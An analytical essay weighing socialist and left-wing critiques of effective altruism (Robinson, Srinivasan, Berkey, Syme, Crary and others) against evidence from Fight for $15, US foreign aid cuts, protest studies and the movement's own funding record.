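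Effective altruists favour neglected problems because they expect diminishing returns, with each added person or dollar achieving less than the last. This seems right for malaria nets but less obviously so for a strike, since a thousand workers might win one that a single worker couldn't.

In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi turns this into an argument against the movement's methods. He defines a systemic intervention as one whose marginal returns increase over some large range of spending. If such interventions exist, people who assume diminishing returns may never consider them. He illustrates this with two altruists, Alice and Bob, who can each support either a systemic intervention or an ordinary one, such as a charity. The numbers are the total good they do.

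| | Bob supports systemic change | Bob supports the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Alice supports systemic change | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice supports the charity | 0.6 | 1 |

If Alice expects Bob to support the charity, she should too, because switching alone would cut the total from 1 to 0.6. Bob can reason the same way about her, so they end up with a total of 1 when they could have had 2 by both switching.

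The obvious solution is for Alice and Bob to talk to each other. Broi agrees, and he rejects the idea that caring about your own impact prevents you from co-operating. The philosopher Jeff McMahan had defended the individualist view by saying, "I am neither a community nor a state." But Broi thinks that if Alice and Bob always look for the best use of the next dollar, they won't notice that the 2 is available, so they will have nothing to talk about. They might also spend money as it comes in when they should be saving for something bigger.

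Broi doesn't claim that any particular systemic intervention is the best option, and he admits that uncontroversial examples are hard to find. A law either passes or fails, so there may well be a threshold of support at which it passes. But campaigners rarely know where that threshold is, which changes the calculation.

Suppose the number of campaigners needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. Then each new campaigner raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, so returns don't rise as the campaign grows. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 5,001 to 10,000. The first 5,000 campaigners add nothing by themselves, and each one after that adds 0.02 points. So Robinson's case is strongest where a small campaign is hopeless and a large one has a real chance. If early reforms attracted new recruits, as he hopes, that would also make returns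 rise.

### Fight for $15

The campaign Robinson accuses Singer and MacAskill of overlooking began in November 2012, when a small group of fast-food workers in New York walked out to demand $15 an hour and a union. Lathrop, Lester and Wilson (2021), in *Quantifying the Impact of the Fight for $15*, a report for the National Employment Law Project (NELP), estimate that by January 2021 it had won over $150 billion a year in extra income for 26 million workers. That is about $5,800 each. (The report prints $5,300, apparently an unweighted average of its state, local and federal figures.)

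They used census data to estimate how much state and local minimum wage increases since 2012 had raised the pay of the workers directly affected, and included raises under a 2014 presidential order on federal contractors. They left out workers earning just above the new minimums and raises by more than 200 employers under pressure, so the estimate is too low in those respects.

But Lathrop and colleagues credit the campaign with all of these increases, and some legislatures would surely have raised their minimum wages without it. MacAskill's question about what would have happened otherwise is the right one to ask here. A stricter count might include only places that had reached $15 or were on their way there, which account for $111 billion.

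Employers can also respond to higher wages by cutting jobs or hours. In a 2019 paper, the economists Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues studied 138 state minimum wage increases and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years. Many of those increases were smaller than a rise to $15, though.

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) paid for much of the campaign. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that criticises unions, reports estimates of the union's spending from $90 million to more than $180 million. The higher estimate comes from a study that a franchise industry association commissioned. NELP isn't neutral either, since the SEIU gave it and its sister organisation $195,000 in 2015, according to Center for Union Facts (2016), another opponent of the campaign.

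Even so, the campaign looks cost-effective. The higher spending estimate, $180 million, runs through 2018, when NELP's *Impact of the Fight for $15* (2018) put the raises at $68 billion a year. If a dollar is worth 20 times as much to someone living on $2 a day as to an American worker, giving $180 million in cash to the very poor would do as much good as $3.6 billion in raises. The campaign would match that if it caused a little over 5% of one year's raises, or about 1% of the raises over five years. The best health charities may do several times as much good as cash, so the campaign would need to have caused a larger share of the raises to match them. The raises also cost employers and their customers money, and some of those customers are poor.

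The larger problem is that Fight for $15 is famous because it won. A donor deciding whether to fund the next campaign needs to know how the average campaign does, including those that disappeared. Even Fight for $15 fell short of its other goal. Sean Redmond, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, notes that the SEIU's membership had barely changed and that the union cut its funding for the campaign's organising committees from nearly $15 million in 2016 to $7.8 million in 2017. Robinson's own plan for socialism began with electing Bernie Sanders president, and Sanders lost the Democratic nomination in 2020.

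### Foreign aid and protest

Government decisions can affect the very poor directly, and on a far larger scale than anything charities do, though a domestic policy such as a minimum wage rise in California does nothing for a child with malaria in Nigeria. In 2025 the US government cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, its foreign aid agency. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* that year, projected that the cuts would cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including more than 4.5 million among children under five.

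The researchers compared death rates in 133 countries over two decades according to how much USAID money each received per person, adjusting for other differences, and then simulated what would happen without most of that money. Their estimate of 14 million deaths has a wide range, roughly 8 to 20 million. It also depends on whether they adjusted for everything that matters and on how much of the money Congress or other donors restore. Still, 14 million is more than 30 times the number of deaths GiveWell expects its funding from 2009 through 2025 to prevent.

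Robinson's tax argument is much stronger when applied to aid instead of the tax, because aid goes to some of the poorest people in the world. Based on the *Lancet* projection, a campaign with a 1% chance of saving a tenth of the aid would save an expected 14,000 lives. Saving that many with malaria nets, at $5,500 per life, would cost $77 million, so the campaign would be a better use of money if it cost less than that. The nearest thing to such a campaign in either book is a step in Singer's plan, writing to your representatives about foreign aid, which Robinson mocks as Singer's idea of "doing politics".

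The cuts also show that a government can stop giving much faster than 150,000 separate donors can. People who lost their medicine in 2025 needed it replaced within weeks, and a movement that might restore the aid in five years would have come too late for them. GiveWell could send some money because its donors had already given it.

It is difficult to study whether protest can change such decisions, because big protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2013 paper on the Tea Party, the American movement for lower taxes and smaller government. The movement held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, and that day's weather was unrelated to local politics. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were larger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010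 elections. Each additional protester added well over one Republican vote, and members of Congress whose districts had large protests went on to vote more conservatively.

So researchers can sometimes estimate what an extra protester adds, at least on average, and the effect can be large for an afternoon's work. Awkwardly for Robinson, these protesters were campaigning against the kind of taxes he wants. An organiser who hopes to add 0.3 percentage points has to allow for opposing organisers.

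## The older left objection and what Robinson adds to it

Left-wing philosophers were accusing Singer of ignoring politics years before the effective altruism movement existed. Paul Gomberg, a Marxist, did so in "The Fallacy of Philanthropy" (2002). Gomberg thinks Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond is misleading because there is only one thing to do, and it doesn't matter for the moment how she got into the water. Hunger is chronic, and what we should do about it depends on its cause, which in his view is largely capitalism. The fallacy is to move from "we must do something about hunger" to "we must give money" without asking about causes. Gomberg also thinks that charity and radical change compete for the same time and money.

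If a child fell into the pond every morning, you would want to build a fence, but you would still have to pull out this morning's child. Gomberg's point doesn't settle how to divide your time between the two.

The political theorist Andrew Kuper debated Singer the same year in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. Kuper objected that Singer told people to give without any theory of how economies and governments work. Without such a theory, he argued, donors can't know whether their gifts help or harm, and trade or investment might sometimes help more. Singer replied that he would happily support anything that worked better than aid, and asked for evidence. Kuper was not a revolutionary, and he later founded an investment firm.

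Pete Mills applied the objection to 80,000 Hours in the *Oxford Left Review* in May 2012, and by 2016 it was widespread. A footnote in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (Berkey 2017) lists 15 articles that make some version of it, including ones by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton, neither of whom is a socialist.

### Snow and Srinivasan

Mathew Snow, a graduate student in philosophy, gave a socialist reading of Peter Singer's drowning child analogy in his Jacobin article *Against Charity* (2015). He argued that most people own only what they and their families need, while profit-seeking institutions own nearly all the food, medicine and land that everyone else has to buy. The bystander who could easily save the child is therefore capital, which "will let [a] drowning stranger die unless it receives adequate payment." On this view, a donor who buys a malaria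 net is paying the bystander to save the child.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who was then earning to give, replied within days in *Anti-Capitalist Effective Altruism* (2015). He agreed that the poor suffer under capitalism, but he couldn't tell what Snow wanted socialists to do with their time or money. "Challenging" capitalism could mean many different activities, and Kaufman expected some to work far better than others. He suspected that socialists who compared them might even back some of GiveWell's charities, since people can organise more easily when they don't have malaria.

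*Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review of *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books*, is harder to answer. Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, liked the book enough to set up a regular donation to a charity it recommends before she had finished reading. She also saw that nothing in effective altruism rules out supporting an anti-capitalist revolution, but she doubted whether its methods could ever recommend one.

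Srinivasan gives the example of a student whom MacAskill helped to decide whether to go into politics. He estimated that an ambitious Oxford student of politics, philosophy and economics had a 1 in 30 chance of becoming an MP. He multiplied that by the resources an MP influences and valued her attempt at £8 million. MacAskill could do this because there have been plenty of MPs to count. Srinivasan asks how the same calculation would work for a would-be revolutionary, who wants a world so different that nobody can put a value or a probability on it. She thinks effective altruists have to rely on ordinary political judgement there. She concludes that theirs has been "a conservative movement", which tries to understand power only "to better align itself with it".

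She also accuses them of assuming that moral theory is about the individual and not "the community, class or state". McMahan was replying to this when he remarked that he is neither a community nor a state. He pointed out that he can decide only what he himself will do. He could try to change the state, but he might well have less chance of helping anyone that way.

### Berkey's dilemma

Berkey, who teaches at the Wharton business school, tried to show that none of these criticisms could refute effective altruism. Some invented numbers illustrate his argument. You have $5,500, enough to save one life with malaria nets. You could instead give it to a campaign for a new economic order, raising its chance of success by one in a million.

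Suppose success would save ten million lives. The donation to the campaign would then save ten lives on average, and an effective altruist should prefer it to the nets. A critic who favors the campaign for this reason is applying effective altruism. Now suppose success would save only 10,000 lives, so the donation would save a hundredth of a life on average. A critic who still insists on the campaign disagrees with effective altruism, but is asking you to let someone die for a tiny expected benefit. So the objection is either compatible with effective altruism's principles or implausible.

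A critic could say that justice matters as well as welfare. Berkey replies that effective altruists can value justice too, and that there is less reason to aim for a just world when you have almost no chance of bringing it about. Critics can't easily appeal to respect for the poor either, because big reforms are slow and many of the people who would benefit are not the ones who need bed nets this year. A writer for Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, expressed Berkey's view by asking whether a battlefield doctor should stop treating the wounded to protest against the war.

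Berkey allows that effective altruists might all be obliged to go beyond charity and work on institutional reform, if the evidence pointed that way, and he admits that their publicity has tended to suggest otherwise. He also notes that they spend money on reducing the risk of human extinction, where the chance of making a difference may be tiny, so they can't dismiss revolution just for being a long shot. But many of their left-wing critics think the work on extinction is absurd, and Berkey can't see what principle would put a long-shot revolution ahead of both malaria nets and long-shot attempts to prevent extinction.

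This last point fits Robinson well. He complains in *Defective Altruism* that people who worry about AI use made-up probabilities "to make hunches look like hard science", and he tells readers to ask for proof, but he gives no probability for socialism himself.

### Ways out of the dilemma

Effective altruists say that each of us should do the most good we can. In Broi's example, Alice and Bob both follow that rule when they support the charity, yet together they pass up something twice as good. The philosopher Alexander Dietz, in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019), looks for a solution in what people owe as a group. He thinks the rule leaves out an obligation that Alice and Bob have together.

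Berkey had already granted that groups can have obligations. He denies that doing your part always comes first, regardless of what others can be expected to do. Suppose the whole village ought to build the fence around the pond, but only you have turned up, and one person can't build it. If a child falls in, you should stop work and rescue the child. Later in 2019 Berkey published a reply to Dietz, defending effective altruism against the charge that it neglects collective obligations.

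That seems right about a lone villager and about McMahan, but it is less convincing for a movement with its own careers service and a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For such organisations, what "we" should do together is quite a practical question. If 80,000 Hours decided that union organising needed a thousand graduates, it could try to send them all at once.

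Timothy Syme, a socialist philosopher, argued in 2019 that effective altruists look at the wrong evidence because they trust trials and measured outcomes. To judge whether capitalism causes poverty, or how movements win, you need history, political economy and the study of social movements, which can't be tested that way and are always controversial. Someone who leaves these out will favour the present system while thinking they are politically neutral. Syme also suggests that charity may do harm by reinforcing the idea that what the rich do with their money is nobody else's business.

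In an online discussion of the paper, a sceptical effective altruist pointed out that this would imply that a $1 million gift for malaria nets, which saves about 200 lives, strengthens the norms of capitalism enough to cause more than 200 deaths. The sceptic said Syme had given no reason to believe that, and saw less than a 1% chance that socialism would have done better than the economic growth since 1950. Syme answered that socialism might save so many lives that even a small contribution to it could do as much good as buying nets. He had included a rough calculation in an early draft but took it out after review because it seemed to contradict his defence of evidence that can't be quantified.

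Syme argues that effective altruists have misjudged what does the most good, which doesn't refute effective altruism's principles. But this would be a serious mistake for people whose whole purpose is to find out what does the most good. Berkey's dilemma protects the principles, but it is no defence against the charge that effective altruists apply them badly.

Alice Crary rejects the principles themselves. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), she complains that left-wing critics have mostly been too lenient, because urging effective altruists to consider institutions only asks them to be better effective altruists. She thinks talk of doing the "most good" is confused because it assumes we can step back from every particular point of view and compare the value of whole states of the world. In her view, we often need the perspective of a particular life and history to see what is wrong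 with how someone is treated.

If Crary is right, the dilemma doesn't arise, because it depends on adding up outcomes. But her claim has to cover simple cases as well as hard ones, and it doesn't seem confused to think that saving ten children from malaria does more good than saving one.

### Robinson's answer to Berkey

Robinson accepts Berkey's point that a socialist could be an effective altruist. He also shares the view that replacing capitalist institutions is the best way to maximise human flourishing: "I believe that conclusion myself."

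This is odd, since Robinson spends much of the same essay attacking the attempt to maximise the good. The two can be reconciled, because you can think that socialism would make people's lives go best without thinking that anything which makes lives go best is right. Robinson needs this distinction. He jokes that it would be easy to write an effective altruist's defence of Stalinism, but a socialist who recognised no limits on the pursuit of flourishing could write one just as easily.

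Robinson believes in promoting welfare as far as possible within moral limits, which is roughly how Chappell describes effective altruism. He also can't use Crary's argument that talk of "the most good" is confused, because it would apply equally to the claim that socialism does the most good.

His other target, "the actually-existing Effective Altruism movement", avoids this problem, and effective altruists can't complain that it is unfair. *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (Berkey 2020) starts from a definition of effective altruism, cited with approval by Singer, as both "a philosophy and social movement". The philosophy could be fine even if the movement is bad.

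Robinson's phrase echoes "actually existing socialism", the term Soviet-bloc governments used in the 1970s for their own system. He judges effective altruism by the movement as it exists, but he doesn't apply that test to socialism. He counts an institution as socialist only if ordinary people control it, so by his definition those governments' record isn't evidence against socialism. A fair comparison would be between the actual effective altruism movement and the actual left, including the left's defeats.

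Much of Robinson's 2022 essay was not new. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *Defective Altruism by Nathan J Robinson in Current Affairs*, a commenter dismissed it as the usual "utilitarianism is bad" stuff, which had been around long before effective altruism. That is true of the philosophy, most of which Robinson takes from Hoel. Much of the political argument was already in Srinivasan. Robinson even repeats her experiment with the 80,000 Hours career quiz. Both first got consulting as their result. When they claimed to be bad at maths, among other things, her result changed to politics and his to the civil service.

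Robinson goes further than Snow in answering Kaufman. Snow told socialists to challenge capitalism, while Robinson names campaigns to join and reforms to demand, though he doesn't say which deserve help first. He also discusses recruitment, which the earlier critics hardly touched. He thinks the movement diverts "bright young idealists" who would otherwise have worked on housing, labour organising, climate change or journalism.

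If that were true, effective altruists would have to count it as a harm. But the claim depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is the question MacAskill tells people to ask, and Robinson's only evidence is the story of the law student. Some of the people who joined would surely have become management consultants anyway and donated nothing.

### The movement's political record

Robinson writes that Singer and MacAskill "don't know much about politics and aren't very interested in it". He overstates this, since *Doing Good Better*, which he had read, includes the student who wanted to be an MP and discusses criminal justice reform. Robinson also quotes Singer as dismissive of people who want "more revolutionary change". In that passage of *The Life You Can Save*, Singer tells readers who really believe such change is needed to put their time and money into organisations working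 for it, but adds that if the revolution has little chance, they should look for something with better prospects. Berkey says much the same at greater length.

The movement's funders were also spending heavily on politics by the time Robinson wrote. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States between 2013 and 2021, according to a review by Nuño Sempere, an effective altruist. Sempere thought the money would probably have done more good elsewhere. Open Philanthropy also funded work on immigration and housing policy, and supported the 2018 ballot measure in California that banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. In 2022 a political committee that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who came a distant second in a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon. In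 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the California AI bill that the governor vetoed.

Effective altruism does try to change laws and institutions. But Robinson's complaint in the essay is about social movements, and most of this work does not come from one. A foundation chooses a cause and pays experts to write proposals and lobbyists to promote them. The public at most votes at the end. In a union, the members elect the leaders, argue with their colleagues and go on strike, and the union can achieve nothing unless they take part. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants can change a law, but people as rich as they are still decide which laws to change.

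There are exceptions. Open Philanthropy was an important funder of Fed Up, a campaign in which low-paid workers and community groups pressed the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates low so that more people could find work. The campaign closely fits what Robinson wants, but his essay doesn't mention it. Fed Up also shows that a grant can pay for mass participation, as the SEIU's money did in Fight for $15. Still, Open Philanthropy gave Fed Up a few million dollars at most, and many times as much to research and advocacy by professionals.

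The movement's money has since moved towards artificial intelligence. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), by Jacob Davis, reports that Coefficient Giving granted about $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. Global health and development got about $150 million, or 18%. Davis thinks much of the AI money supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for effective altruists themselves.

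These figures sort grants by cause, so they don't show how much went to politics. They also leave out donors who give through GiveWell, which directed $427 million in roughly the same year, nearly all of it to help people in poor countries. Even if GiveWell's total includes all of Coefficient's $150 million, the two organisations together put at least $427 million into global health and poverty. The movement doesn't look like it is just funding itself, since that amount is not far short of the $490 million.

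Davis also argues that AI safety can't count as neglected when Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as focused on safety, has gone public at about $1.5 trillion. But that figure is what investors think the company's business is worth, and we can infer very little from it about how much anyone spends on making AI safe.

Davis's position is strikingly far from that of Snow, who wrote in the same magazine 11 years earlier. Davis finds it hard to deny that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better place to give than many of its rivals, and says the main problem with effective altruism is not its founding principles. He faults Coefficient Giving by its own tests of whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable. Robinson's move from criticizing the philosophy to criticizing the existing movement works better for Davis than in Robinson's own essay, because Davis doesn't also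 have to show that the philosophy is rotten.

Other critics on the left now write mostly about the movement's supporters in the technology industry. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a *New Republic* article, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. This argument doesn't explain why the Trump administration, which has its own allies in Silicon Valley, attacks effective altruists for spreading "AI doom".

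Singer's answer to that administration in October 2026 gives Robinson some unexpected support. Singer describes effective altruism as tens of thousands of people who donate and choose useful careers. As an example of its influence on AI, he says it inspired leaders of AI companies to call for slower development. This example involves persuading the people in charge, and Singer doesn't mention organising anyone.

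He also writes that the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. By his figures, one government may have undone in under two years about as much good as the movement's favourite charities had done since 2009. In *The Life You Can Save* he at least asked readers to write to their representatives about aid. This time he suggests no way for them to help restore the money, and his closing advice, just before the midterm elections, is addressed to the administration.
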